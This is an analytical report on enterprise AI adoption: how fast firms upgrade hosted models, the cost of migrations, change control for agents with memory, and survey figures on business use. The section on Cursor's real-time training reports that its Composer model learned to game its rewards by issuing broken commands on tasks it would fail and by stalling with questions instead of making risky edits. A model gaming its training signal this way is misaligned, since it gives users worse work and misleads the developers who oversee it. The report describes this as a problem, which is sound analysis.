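Some customers switch to new models quickly. Menlo Ventures (2025), an investment firm that backs Anthropic, surveyed 150 technical decision-makers at start-ups and large enterprises in the summer of 2025. Over the previous year, 66% had upgraded to a newer model from the same supplier, 11% had changed supplier, and 23% had not switched models. Within a month of its release, Claude 4 Sonnet had 45% of Anthropic's users. The share using the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 83% to 16%, although part of that fall probably happened before Claude 4, because Claude 3.7 had come out in February.

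Everybody in the survey was building AI applications, so it is weak evidence about ordinary manufacturers or hospitals. Menlo Ventures also profits if people believe that businesses rush to the newest Claude model. But Fradkin, an independent economist, found similar behaviour in *Demand for LLMs* (2025), using daily data from OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to hundreds of models through one connection. Use of a new model jumped on release and levelled off within a few weeks. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out on 24 February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell, while use of GPT-4o and DeepSeek showed no obvious change.

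Datadog's records, which come from more than a thousand customers, also show a fast start. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 17% of organisations in its first month, whereas SQL Server 2025 was on 1% of servers after five months. But the two figures measure different things. An organisation counts as a user of Sonnet 4.6 if it sends the model any work, perhaps for one programmer's experiment, and more than 70% of the organisations use at least three models. A server normally runs only one version of SQL Server, so a new version gains a server only when somebody replaces an older version or sets up a new machine.

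Organisations drop old models much more slowly than they adopt new ones. In March 2026, 22% of organisations in Datadog's data still used GPT-4o, which was 22 months old. It was also the most common model in the requests Datadog examined, although OpenAI had already removed it from ChatGPT. A year earlier, GPT-4o had been close to the standard choice. A survey by the investment firm a16z (2025) found that enterprises had put it into production more often than any other OpenAI model.

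Many firms seem to try new models without moving their existing work. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) studied data from OpenRouter and Microsoft's cloud. They found that more firms were using several models than before, but most still concentrated their use on one, which suggests that the others were mainly experiments. New models can also attract new work. After Google released Gemini 2.0 Flash in February 2025, Fradkin found that its use rose rapidly without a matching fall in the use of similar models.

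*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenRouter and a16z, offers an explanation for why some work stays on the same model. The study grouped users by the month in which they first tried a model and followed each group over time. Most groups shrank quickly, but about 40% of the people who started with Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025, or with Gemini 2.5 Pro in June, were still active on that model five months later. Aubakirova and colleagues argue that these models were the first to do certain jobs well enough, so users built their systems around them and had little reason to switch.

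That may be right, but the data can't establish it. The researchers didn't see what users asked the models to do, so they couldn't check whether those who stayed had a special kind of job for them. People who try a model in its first month may simply be heavier users, who would keep returning to any model they liked. The test of activity is also weak, because someone who has moved nearly all their work elsewhere still counts as active if they come back during the month. And OpenRouter's traffic is not typical of business, since role-play, in which users chat with invented characters, takes up nearly as much of it as programming.

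### The average age of a model in use

The mean-age calculation for SQL Server also works for AI models. *State of LLMs on the Application Layer* (felixkrauth, 2025) gives the shares of the 15 most used models in September 2025 at more than 20,000 organisations, all customers of Langfuse, which makes software for monitoring AI applications. The table groups models that were released together and gives their ages in mid-September. The last column shows the time since the same supplier released a clear successor.

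| Model | Released | Share of use | Age in months | Months since a successor came out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | July 2024 | 14.2% | 13.9 | 5.0 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 10.9% | 16.1 | 5.0 |
| GPT-4.1, mini and nano | April 2025 | 19.1% | 5.0 | 1.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | June 2025 | 9.4% | 2.9 | 0 |
| GPT-5, mini and nano | August 2025 | 8.3% | 1.3 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | February 2025 | 3.7% | 7.3 | 2.9 |
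| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | 3.6% | 3.8 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | February 2025 | 1.5% | 6.7 | 3.8 |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | 1.5% | 5.0 | 1.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | June 2024 | 0.6% | 14.8 | 6.7 |

The top 15 models account for 72.8% of use. Their ages in months, multiplied by their percentage shares, add up to 574, so their mean age is 574 divided by 72.8, or about 8 months. For SQL Server it was 6.2 years. The remaining 27% of use went to other models, some of which were probably older. Even if those averaged three years old, the overall mean would be less than 16 months.

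The time since a successor came out averaged about 2.4 months, compared with 3.6 years for SQL Server. Even so, about 70% of the use in the table went to models that already had a successor. Customers were usually behind, but they couldn't be far behind because the models were so new.

felixkrauth concludes that a model has an effective life of about six months. The same figures make that hard to accept as a general rule, since the two most used models were 14 and 16 months old.

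The low average age could also mislead in a more serious way, because it doesn't prove that anybody upgraded. Suppose that use of AI grows by a factor of g each year, that every new application starts on the newest model, and that no application ever changes its model. If the growth is steady, the average age of the work is

mean age = 1 / ln(g) years

If use quadruples every year, the mean age is 0.72 years, or nearly nine months. That is close to the 8 months calculated from the table, though in this example nobody has ever upgraded. Spending has grown almost as fast as use does in the example. Menlo Ventures estimates that businesses' spending on access to models rose from $3.5 billion to $8.4 billion between its reports of November 2024 and July 2025, a rate of nearly fourfold a year.

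Growth also explains how an old model can lose market share without losing customers. OpenAI's share of organisations in Datadog's data fell from 75% to 63% in a year, while the number of organisations using its models more than doubled. GPT-4o mini's share in the Langfuse data averaged 24.2% over the 12 months before September 2025 and was 14.2% that month, but its total use may still have risen.

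Fradkin provides the better evidence that customers upgrade, because he measured how much text each model processed, and the absolute amount fell for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The Menlo Ventures survey, in which 66% of respondents upgraded, supports his finding. Together they suggest that programmers and firms building AI products often replace a model within weeks. There is much less evidence about cases such as an insurer that connected a model to its claims system in 2024 and has not changed it since, but GPT-4o's position in Datadog's data suggests that a lot of this kind of work stays on the older model.

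### What breaks when the model changes

Switching to a newer hosted model can be as simple as editing its name in a settings file, but finding out what else the switch has changed takes more work.

*As AI Models Age Out, Enterprises Pay the Price* (Eddy, 2026) describes the work of moving to a new model. A firm often runs the old and new models side by side while it gradually moves its users across. It has to retest every prompt, because the new model may respond differently to the same words. If the firm had trained the old model further on its own data, it may have to pay to do that again. It also has to check that users can't get the new model to bypass its safeguards, for instance by asking it to play a character.

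Changing the model also causes problems in the systems and routines around it. Newer models often produce longer answers. If a claims system is built to receive either "pay" or "refer" and the new model adds a sentence of explanation, the next program may reject the answer. Staff who had learned which mistakes to look for in the old model have to learn the new model's mistakes, and somebody has to rewrite their guidance.

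Eddy gives no costs, but a rough calculation shows what they depend on. Suppose an insurer uses one model for 15 tasks and keeps 200 test cases for each, which makes 3,000 answers to check. If software can mark four-fifths of them and a person spends three minutes on each of the other 600, the check takes 30 hours of staff time. An insurer with three such models, each replaced twice a year, would spend 180 hours a year on these checks, which is about a month of one person's work and much less than a typical database migration takes.

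The work grows quickly if the insurer has no test cases. Someone then has to write them and decide what counts as a good answer, which nobody at the firm may have had to do before. The same model can also give different answers to the same question, so one successful run is weak evidence that it works. If a person has to check three answers per case instead of one, the 180 hours become 540.

The two experts Eddy quotes differ on how unusual this is. Karen Panetta, a fellow of the engineering association IEEE, says good software practice has always required firms to retest after a change, and that AI mainly adds the cost of retraining and rewriting prompts. Ashish Nadkarni of the research firm IDC expects AI to make updating old applications "10 times harder". The number is a figure of speech, but his reason is plausible. Once a firm has built prompts, automated steps and other programs around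 a model, it can't easily tell which of them depend on the model's old behaviour.

Firms can prepare for this by keeping the model separate from the rest of the application. Datadog recommends a gateway, a single service that all requests to models pass through, so that engineers can change a model in one place. It also recommends continuously testing the answers models give in live use. A gateway makes it easier to switch models, but someone still has to decide whether the new model's answers are good enough.

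Datadog found that its customers were quick to try new models and slow to retire old ones. It warns that firms have to monitor the quality, speed and cost of each extra model. A firm can postpone a difficult migration by leaving old work on the old model, but it then has to test and maintain both.

A firm can't keep using an old hosted model forever. A hospital can run Windows 7 for years after Microsoft stops supporting it, but when a supplier shuts off a hosted model, any application that still depends on it stops working or has to use a replacement. Nadkarni warns that some firms will have to upgrade before their own systems are ready. Retirement therefore removes the very old versions that appear in every count of databases and operating systems. The firms that would still be using them, which are probably the least prepared, have to test replacements on the supplier's schedule.

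### Deployment and diffusion

When a supplier runs the software, users get a new version with almost no delay, but they may still take a long time to use what it offers. Narayanan and Kapoor write in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that "deployment is not diffusion". Deployment makes a capability available to users. They argue that measuring diffusion requires knowing how many people use the capability, for how long and for what.

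They apply this to an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors said they used AI, including doctors who used it to transcribe dictated notes. About 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. Chatbots improved a great deal in that year, and any doctor with an internet connection could use one.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that instant deployment has probably made diffusion slightly faster, but they think it has had a larger effect on how fast AI seems to be spreading. People who wanted the internet in the 1990s had to wait until they could afford a computer and a connection, and by then many had learned to use it at work or at a friend's house. New AI capabilities reach everyone at once, so people constantly have to decide whether to use them, and they usually decide not to.

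Suppliers can also shorten the delay in use, although this takes more effort than a software update. OpenAI, for example, sends engineers to work with customers such as the tractor maker John Deere, and directly with farmers, on tools that recommend how much pesticide to apply. This is the same kind of co-invention that slowed the move away from mainframes, but here the supplier does part of the work. Such help spreads more slowly than a model update, which OpenAI can release to all its customers in an afternoon, because its engineers can visit only a few farms in that time.

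People can be slow to use a new capability even when it needs no installation, approval or retesting, as they were with ChatGPT's "thinking" models. Narayanan and Kapoor's figure of under 1% of users a day, nearly a year after release, probably describes people on the free plan. In August 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, put daily use before GPT-5 at under 1% for free users and 7% for Plus subscribers, who were already paying for access to these models. Within days of GPT-5's release, the shares rose to 7% and 24%.

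## Agents that learn on the job and the rules made for fixed software

Firms designed change control for software that stays the same until somebody changes it. A new hosted model normally has a name and a release date, so a firm can tell that something has changed. But an agent that learns on the job can treat the same invoice differently on Monday and on Friday with no release in between.

### What change control assumes

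Rules for changes like those in PCI DSS, the payment-card standard, make sense only if four things are true:

- The system has an identifiable version, so people know what they are approving.
- There is a before and an after. Somebody proposes the change, and it happens at a known time.
- Test results stay valid until the next change.
- There is a way back if the change goes wrong.

A hospital's move to Windows 11 fits all four assumptions. The version has a name, each PC gets it on a particular night, a test from March is still useful in June, and staff can reinstall Windows 10 if a scanner stops working. Hosted models already weaken the last assumption, because suppliers eventually retire old versions. Learning can weaken all four, but how much depends on where the agent stores what it learns.

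### Four kinds of learning

| Kind of learning | Who switches it on | What the firm can test | What can be reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent keeps notes | The supplier (by default), an administrator or the user | The agent with its notes as they stood on one day | Single notes, if someone finds them |
| The supplier tunes a model for one customer | The customer | The tuned model, before staff use it | The whole tuning, while the earlier model is still available |
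| The supplier trains on many customers' use and ships new weights | The supplier | Whichever weights the supplier is running that day | Usually nothing, except by the supplier |
| The weights change during work | Probably the customer, once a supplier offers it | A saved copy from one moment | Everything learned since the last saved copy |

If an agent learns by keeping notes, a firm would need to approve the model, its instructions and everything in its memory. In ChatGPT Business, memories belong to one account and users can't share them, according to OpenAI's *Memory FAQ (Business Version)*. Forty clerks who start with the same assistant therefore end up with forty slightly different ones, and testing one assistant gives only weak evidence about the other 39.

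Notes have the advantage that people can read them, but what people see may be incomplete. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* explains that the newer form of memory continually updates a summary of what it has learned about the user, and that the summary may leave out details that still affect answers. To remove a fact, the user may have to delete the saved memory, the chat where the fact first came up, and any copy in a file or connected app. If a wrong project code is still in an old email, the assistant may pick it up again. Deleting the note also doesn't recover money the agent has already paid to the wrong account.

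An agent's memory can change even when nobody teaches it anything. If a firm sets its own retention period for chats, Claude may delete memory entries that haven't been updated within that period, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. Suppose a firm keeps chats for 90 days, and in June a clerk teaches Claude that one builder's bills need a project code. By October, Claude could have lost that lesson because of a privacy rule that nobody thought of as a software change.

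Tuning a model for one customer fits change control best. The firm gives the supplier, say, 2,000 corrected invoices, the supplier trains a separate copy of the model on them, and the firm compares it with the existing one before choosing between them. The chosen copy then stays fixed until someone trains it again, so it learns periodically rather than on the job.

Weights that change during work would be the hardest to manage. If an agent has learned 300 things since Monday and one of them is wrong, restoring Monday's copy also removes the other 299. A firm can delete a single note, but nobody has a dependable way to remove one lesson from a model's weights. None of the business products described below changes its model's weights during work.

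### Five hundred invoices without a mistake

Suppose a property company tests an invoice agent on 500 invoices, and it gets every one right. If the agent's true error rate is p, and mistakes are independent of one another, the chance of a perfect score is

(1 − p)^500

This equals 5% when p is about 0.006. If the true error rate were higher than that, a perfect score would happen less than 5% of the time, so the company can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.6%. (Dividing 3 by the number of cases gives about the same answer.) At 2,000 invoices a month, an error rate of 0.6% would still mean about 12 mistakes.

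The calculation treats the 500 invoices as a random sample of the agent's future work and assumes that the error rate, p, stays constant, but a new note can change it. Suppose a clerk tells the agent to charge one builder's bills to project 12, and the agent stores this as a rule for all builders. If other builders send 2% of the company's invoices, the error rate may rise to 2%, more than three times the bound. The model and its instructions have not changed, but the spring test report is accurate only for the agent as it was before it stored that rule.

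Most notes presumably make the agent better, or nobody would want it to learn. If the agent has passed all 50 of the company's retests, the company has good reason to expect it to pass the next one. But this is confidence in how the agent learns, and change control has no standard procedure for approving a way of learning.

The obvious remedy is to repeat the test. Each round of 500 answers takes 25 hours to check if a person spends three minutes on each answer.

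| When the company tests | Rounds per year | Staff hours per year |
|---|---|---|
| Once, before launch | 1 | 25 |
| Every month | 12 | 300 |
| Every week | 52 | 1,300 |
| After every new note, at ten notes a week | 520 | 13,000 |

The last row amounts to the work of seven or eight full-time employees. Software could mark most of the answers, since the company knows how it handled its old invoices. If it marked four-fifths of them, weekly testing would take 260 hours a year. But the right answers change when the agent learns something legitimate. When the company actually moves a builder to a new project, somebody has to correct the answer key, and the more the agent learns, the more often this happens.

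As an agent's memory grows, its notes can also conflict in more ways. A hundred notes make 4,950 pairs, and a thousand make 499,500. The notes in most pairs are unrelated, but nobody can know in advance which pairs matter, and 500 invoices will test only a few of them.

Repeated tests also cause false alarms. An agent that makes one mistake in every thousand invoices is well within the 0.6% bound, but it has a 39% chance of making at least one mistake in a round of 500. With weekly tests, the company would investigate about 20 failures a year even if the agent never got worse. The company could tolerate one mistake per round, but then a pass would only show that the error rate is below about 0.9%.

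Checking a sample of live invoices takes less work. Checking a hundred a week would take five hours, and a week with no errors would be good evidence that the error rate is below about 3%. Five such weeks would cover 500 invoices and lower that limit to about 0.6%, but only if the agent's many changes over that time made little difference to its accuracy.

The company could instead hold new notes in a queue, test them together at the end of each month, and release them as a single version, such as the October memory. This would restore all four assumptions and take 300 hours a year. Each lesson would be delayed by about two weeks on average, plus the time for testing, so learning on the job would become something like a monthly patch. The optimizer in Microsoft's Foundry platform, which proposes changes and ranks them, would suit this arrangement. Office assistants generally don't work this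 way. Claude, for example, saves memories during a chat, so if a user mentions that a deadline has moved, the next conversation starts with the new date.

### Memory settings in business products

By late 2026 the main office assistants all had some form of memory, and their suppliers had chosen different defaults for business customers.

| Product | Default | What an administrator can do |
|---|---|---|
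| ChatGPT Business | Not stated | Turn memory off for the workspace, which deletes saved memories |
| ChatGPT Enterprise | Newer memory off in healthcare and regulated workspaces; otherwise not stated | Set memory separately for different roles |
| Claude Team and Enterprise | On for the organisation; for individual members, it depends mainly on when the organisation was created | Turn memory off for everyone, which leaves stored memories in place |
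| Microsoft 365 Copilot | On | Turn memory off for everyone or for one group, which leaves saved memories in place |
| Gemini Enterprise | On | Turn memory off for everyone |

In *Managing workspace settings in ChatGPT Enterprise*, OpenAI warns healthcare customers not to enter patient information when they use the newer memory feature, because their privacy agreement with OpenAI doesn't cover it.

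Anthropic turns memory on by default for each member of most organisations created on or after 31 October 2026. In older organisations, memory stays off until the member turns it on, and an owner can't turn it on for them. Two law firms with identical policies could therefore have different memory settings only because one opened its account in September and the other in November.

These defaults are recent. Before 9 September 2026, Anthropic told Team and Enterprise customers that memory was off by default and that turning it off for an organisation permanently deleted everyone's memories. Under the current terms, turning it off deletes nothing, and Claude can use the old memories again if an owner turns it back on. If a firm's recovery plan relied on switching memory off to erase it, that plan would no longer work, even though no software on the firm's computers had to change.

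Microsoft's controls have other gaps. In guidance for the preview version of Copilot memory, Microsoft told administrators that memory would turn on without any action from them. They couldn't restrict what kinds of information it stored, their retention rules didn't apply to it, and memory actions left no entries in the audit log. If an auditor asked in March why Copilot had given a clerk the wrong project code in October, the log wouldn't show when the mistaken memory appeared. Administrators can still search for saved memories and delete them, because Copilot keeps them in a hidden folder of the user's mailbox.

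*Microsoft Introduces Copilot Memory* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2025) explains that administrators can also exclude one group of users from Copilot memory. To try memory in a single department, a firm would have to put everyone else in the excluded group.

Copilot has been getting more material to learn from. A notice reproduced in itelio's *(Updated) Enhanced Personalization via Communication Memory in Copilot* describes memory built from emails, chats and meeting transcripts. This memory is on by default for users with a Copilot licence. Microsoft acknowledges that the memory's summaries may sometimes be wrong and links each one to its source.

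Google's *Configure personalization and memory* describes a single switch that administrators can set for all users of Gemini Enterprise, its platform for company assistants and agents. Gemini in Google Workspace, the company's email and office software, is a separate product. On 2 September 2026 Google (2026) began letting Workspace users store lasting instructions for Gemini, and stated that administrators could not control the feature. Google's *Introducing Workspace Intelligence, with admin controls* (2026) describes a system in which administrators do control which sources Gemini may read. That system draws on a user's current mail, calendar and files, so Gemini's answers can change from one day to the next even if it stores nothing.

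Google gives administrators more warning about new models than about new memories. Google's *Manage web app features* listed the model Gemini 4 Argon as off by default in Gemini Enterprise's main regions until 27 October 2026, when the default would change to on. An administrator could schedule tests before that date, but has no such date for a new instruction that a clerk gives Gemini to remember.

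### Cursor's five-hour cycle

With memory, the model stays the same and the notes around it change. Cursor, which makes a code editor with AI built in, changes the model itself. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe how the company trains its coding model, Composer, on the behaviour of the people using it. (RL is reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's weights to make rewarded behaviour more likely.) Daily Dose of Data Science dates their account to March 2026. Each cycle has five steps:

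1. Cursor runs one set of weights, called a checkpoint, for its users and collects billions of tokens (short pieces of text) from their sessions.
2. It turns users' reactions into rewards. Keeping the model's edit counts in its favour, and an annoyed reply counts against it.
3. It adjusts the weights to make well-received behaviour more likely.
4. It tests the new checkpoint for signs that anything has got worse.
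5. If the results are good, the new checkpoint replaces the old one.

The cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can ship several checkpoints in a day. Hologic took 24 days to check the July 2026 Windows patches for its imaging workstation. At its fastest rate, Cursor could have replaced Composer 115 times in that period. A customer that spent 25 working hours on its own tests would finish days later, and by then Cursor might have replaced the tested model many times.

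The improvements Jackson and colleagues report are small. In trials with Composer 1.5, the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%. Frequent small gains can add up, but there are no figures for the total so far.

The training also taught Composer some bad habits. Cursor at first discarded examples in which the model issued a broken command, so Composer learned to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Later it learned to put off risky edits by asking questions, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed the second problem through monitoring and changed the rewards. Jackson and colleagues write that the rate of edits would otherwise have fallen steeply.

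They argue that this kind of cheating is harder to get away with among real users than in simulated tasks, because people trying to get work done will complain. This is convincing for faults that programmers notice, but less so for a security hole in code that otherwise runs correctly, because a programmer who misses the hole will keep the code and so reward the mistake.

Customers can keep their work out of Cursor's training data by turning on Privacy Mode, according to Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview*. When it is off, Cursor may use their code, prompts and editor actions, according to ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' terms. Cursor's *Privacy and data* is inconsistent about the default. According to one passage, Privacy Mode is on by default for all team members, but another passage mentions only Enterprise teams. Administrators of any team, Enterprise or not, can make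 it compulsory, and new members inherit their team's setting, according to Cursor.

Privacy Mode controls what Cursor takes from a customer. Nothing in Cursor's account of it suggests that it also stops new checkpoints from reaching that customer. A bank could therefore refuse to contribute any code, and its programmers' assistant could still change within a day because of how other companies' programmers reacted to it.

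Jackson and colleagues are exploring ways to tailor Composer to particular organisations, which may eventually give Cursor's customers something easier to manage. If each organisation had its own checkpoint and could decide when to replace it, this would be ordinary tuning for one customer. But if Cursor replaced the checkpoint every few hours, the customer would get a more useful model without having any more time to test it.

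### How many firms leave learning on

None of these suppliers' documents gives the number of firms that have turned memory on or left it on. The nearest figure comes from Cursor, which reported that 50% of its users had Privacy Mode on, as Willison (2025) noted in May 2025. That figure counts users rather than firms, predates Composer's live training, and measures unwillingness to share code rather than unwillingness to use a model that learns.

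Even a count of settings would be a poor measure of use, because a firm that never opened Copilot's settings page would count as having memory on, just like a firm whose staff rely on it every day. The evidence about what firms will do therefore comes mostly from the controls and defaults that suppliers have chosen, and it points to three outcomes.

### Off, confined or unnoticed

Some firms will switch learning off, most likely hospitals and other regulated organisations. Suppliers have often made that choice for them. OpenAI leaves its newer memory off by default in healthcare and regulated workspaces, and Anthropic doesn't offer its newer memory to organisations with health-privacy or public-sector agreements. For these firms the lag could be longer than for any Windows upgrade. An old version of Windows eventually stops getting security patches, which forces firms to decide whether to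 upgrade. But a firm can leave memory off for as long as the supplier offers the switch, and the only disadvantage that grows over time is falling behind competitors whose agents learn.

Other firms will allow learning in one team or for one task. Suppliers have built several controls for this:

- OpenAI lets administrators allow memory by role, and users can limit memory to a single project.
- Claude keeps a separate memory for each project.
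- Gemini Enterprise can require an administrator's approval before staff share skills, which are reusable instructions for a task.

Suppliers presumably built these boundaries because customers asked for them, but that doesn't prove that many firms use them. Information can also cross them. If a Claude user has memory turned on, Claude can use what it learned in a project in chats outside that project, unless the user changes a setting on the project's page. A finance team that wanted to keep what Claude learned from its invoices separate would have to know that the setting exists.

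Confining an agent makes most sense when its mistakes are expensive and easy to count. The property company with the invoice agent has a reason to pay for 300 hours of testing a year, but a marketing team whose assistant remembers that the director dislikes exclamation marks does not.

In the remaining firms, learning will arrive as content that isn't classed as a change under any rule, as CrowdStrike's rule files did. Customers may have to do very little, as with Copilot's memory of past chats. Microsoft offered this feature as a preview from November 2025 and scheduled its general release for mid-September to late October 2026, about eight months later than an earlier plan, according to Microsoft's *MC1158329* (2025). Administrators didn't have to act if memory was already on, so almost all the delay for their firms came from Microsoft. Memory stayed off where administrators had turned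 it off.

Other routes are even less visible. The French company Mistral AI doesn't train on enterprise customers' data by default, and only an administrator can opt in. But an employee who clicks thumbs up or thumbs down on an answer and adds a comment gives Mistral permission to use that exchange to improve its models, and few firms would think to have a change board review such feedback.

The evidence is strongest for this last outcome, at least for notes in ordinary offices, because Microsoft and Google turn memory on by default and Anthropic now does so for most new customers. But what spreads without delay is fairly modest, since an assistant that remembers a user's projects and preferred style has not learned to do that person's job. Its notes also usually stay in one account or one firm, and by default OpenAI doesn't train its models on business customers' content, so this kind of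 learning adds little to the experience companies share. Cursor's training does pool experience, though customers can opt out in their settings.

One firm can have all three outcomes at once. A hospital might leave Copilot's memory on for its office staff because nobody checked the setting, let an invoice agent learn under monthly tests, and forbid memory in the assistant that summarises patients' records. Its IT director could truthfully answer either yes or no if asked whether the hospital had adopted AI that learns on the job.

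## How fast businesses are taking up AI, and the dispute over why

Like that IT director, statisticians who count AI users get an answer that depends on what counts as use. In the two weeks to 1 November 2026, 25% of American businesses with employees used AI somewhere in the business. But at the start of that year, at most about 2% had used it to replace more than a small number of tasks.

### Firms that use AI at all

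The US Census Bureau added questions about AI to its regular business survey in September 2023. At first, 3.7% of businesses said they had used AI in the previous two weeks to produce goods or services, and by late 2025 about 10% did (Tabarrok 2026, *AI and Employment*). The Bureau then broadened the question to cover any business function, so a bakery that wrote its adverts with ChatGPT now clearly counted. The share jumped to about 18% because of the new wording rather than a sudden increase in AI use.

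Under the broader wording, the share rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, according to the Census figures in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. The Bureau then changed the wording again because of an executive order, and now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI" (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). The next two results were 24.2% and 25.0%, so the new name seems to have made little difference.

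Large firms are ahead, as they were with Windows 11. In Willison's averages for the six surveys to early October, 40.7% of businesses with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with between 21% and 24% in every size group below 50. But a large firm has more teams that might use AI, and it can answer yes if any one of them does. If a company had ten teams, each independently as likely to use AI as a business with 20 to 49 employees, the chance that at least one used it would be about 93%, more than twice the actual rate for large firms. Perhaps one approval covers every team in a big company, or the person who fills in the survey doesn't know what every team does.

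In the European Union, 20% of businesses used AI in 2025, according to Eurostat's *Digitalisation in Europe* (2026). The figure covers businesses with ten or more employees and is up from 7.7% in 2021, according to The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies*. The 2025 share ranged from 5.2% in Romania to 42% in Denmark.

Two countries' figures for 2026 show much faster growth. The share of German enterprises using AI rose from 26% to 37% in a year, according to Destatis' *Mehr als jedes dritte Unternehmen nutzt 2026 künstliche Intelligenz* (2026). That 11-point rise is almost as large as the whole EU's between 2021 and 2025. Statistics Finland's *Of enterprises 55 per cent used artificial intelligence technologies in 2026* (2026) reports a 17-point rise, to 55% of all enterprises. Among those with at least 100 employees, the share was 83%.

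Other surveys give much higher figures for the United States, mostly because they count something else. The first two rows of the table come from a Census Bureau study, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026), and the last two come from TechInformed.

| What is counted, around the end of 2025 | Share |
|---|---|
| Firms that use AI in any business function | 18% |
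| The same firms, weighted by number of employees | 32% |
| Workers who use generative AI for work | 41% |
| Workers whose employer has adopted AI | 78% |

If one marketing team at an insurer with 5,000 employees uses a chatbot, the insurer adds one firm to the first count and 5,000 people to the last. Weighting can't explain the whole gap, though, because the 32% and 78% figures should measure nearly the same thing. TechInformed reports the Federal Reserve's explanations, which include how each survey words its question, how much use it takes to count as adoption, what the respondent knows, and the respondent's wish to look modern. A separate weakness of the Census survey is that only about 10% of the businesses it approached for the study answered.

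### How much they use it

Bonney and colleagues asked businesses that use AI which parts of the business used it, and 57% named three or fewer. The most common were sales and marketing (52%), strategy and business development (45%) and IT (41%). Distribution, production and sourcing were among the least common. Staff used generative AI most for writing and editing, followed by searching for information and analysing documents.

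Some of this use happens without any decision by the firm, and a change board can't delay a tool it doesn't know about. According to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, workers used AI for their tasks in 23% of firms, but only 18% of firms reported using it in a business function.

People also spend little time using AI. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. 69% of their firms used AI, but the executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, or about 4% of a 40-hour week. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, gives a similar figure for work in general, with AI assisting in 5.7% of tasks at the end of 2025.

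Nine in ten of the executives said AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years. The Census Bureau found even fewer businesses reporting an effect on jobs. In its winter 2025–26 survey, 2.3% of businesses said AI had raised their total employment in the previous six months, 2.0% said it had reduced it, and the rest reported no change. Those percentages probably cover only businesses that use AI, because when the Bureau first asked the question two years earlier, 5.4% reported an effect, while only about 5% of all businesses used AI.

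### Agents in routine operation

No official survey cited here counts agents separately. The Census Bureau's main question listed both "virtual agents" and voice recognition as examples of AI, so a firm using an agent to settle insurance claims would give the same answer as one using voice recognition to dictate letters.

Figures from the study by Bonney and colleagues give a rough upper limit of 1.8% for the share of firms that let agents run a whole process. About 18% of firms used AI. Two-thirds of those used it only to help people with their tasks, so at most 34% had replaced any tasks. Of the firms that had replaced tasks, 71% had replaced only a small number, so 29% had replaced more. Multiplying 18%, 34% and 29% gives 1.8% of all firms. This group presumably includes the firms that let agents run a whole process, but it also includes firms that replaced tasks with much simpler software.

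A European survey from October 2026 supports the same conclusion. The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (2026) reports that 42% of small and mid-sized companies used AI or algorithmic management (software that helps managers with tasks such as scheduling shifts). Most users described their use as limited and experimental, and only 2% fully automated decisions. The 2% figure doesn't measure the use of agents either, because an agent can do a day's work and still leave the final decision to a person.

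### Revenue grew tenfold while most firms changed little

Anthropic's revenue grew from almost nothing to $100 million during 2023, to $1 billion during 2024 and to between $9 billion and $10 billion during 2025. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave Patel these figures early in 2026, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He guessed that growth would slow somewhat that year. But it had sped up by September, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year, according to Todd. Growing tenfold a year from $9.5 billion would have taken it to only about $53 billion by then.

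Todd's review compares 18 months of AI forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion of annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) by the end of 2026. The two companies had reached $100 billion by July. Even in *AI 2027*, a scenario of unusually fast AI progress, the leading company's revenue is only $38 billion a year in September 2026. But Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now.

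These results are compatible because a small number of heavy users can pay for most of the growth. Amodei described a large customer whose leaders have to justify spending $50 million and plan a rollout to 3,000 developers, which comes to about $16,700 per developer. Two thousand customers each spending $50 million a year would bring in $100 billion annually, and the Census Bureau's sample alone contains 1.2 million businesses. Some revenue also comes from individual subscribers, so fewer large customers would be needed to reach that total.

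The sums are also small compared with what people earn. Patel puts the world's wages at more than $50 trillion a year, and $100 billion is 0.2% of that. AI companies' revenue could double several times and still be a small share of the world's pay.

Spending on AI also doesn't prove that a firm gets more done. Patel cited a 2025 study in which experienced programmers felt more productive with AI but were about 20% less productive. Amodei replied that the gains at Anthropic were unmistakable, and estimated that coding models now sped up its work by 15% to 20% overall, up from about 5% six months earlier. Models have improved a great deal since the study, but AI revenue can still come from customers who feel more productive without having measured the benefit.

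### Do organisations or missing abilities set the pace?

Narayanan and Kapoor think organisations, laws and habits limit how fast AI spreads, however capable it becomes. Suppose a model could read scans better than any radiologist. A hospital would still need a regulator's permission to rely on it, an insurer willing to pay for it, a rule about who signs the report, and new jobs for the staff who used to do the reading. Improving the model would not make any of this happen faster. Their argument also explains why people ignore abilities that already exist, as most ChatGPT users did with the "thinking" models.

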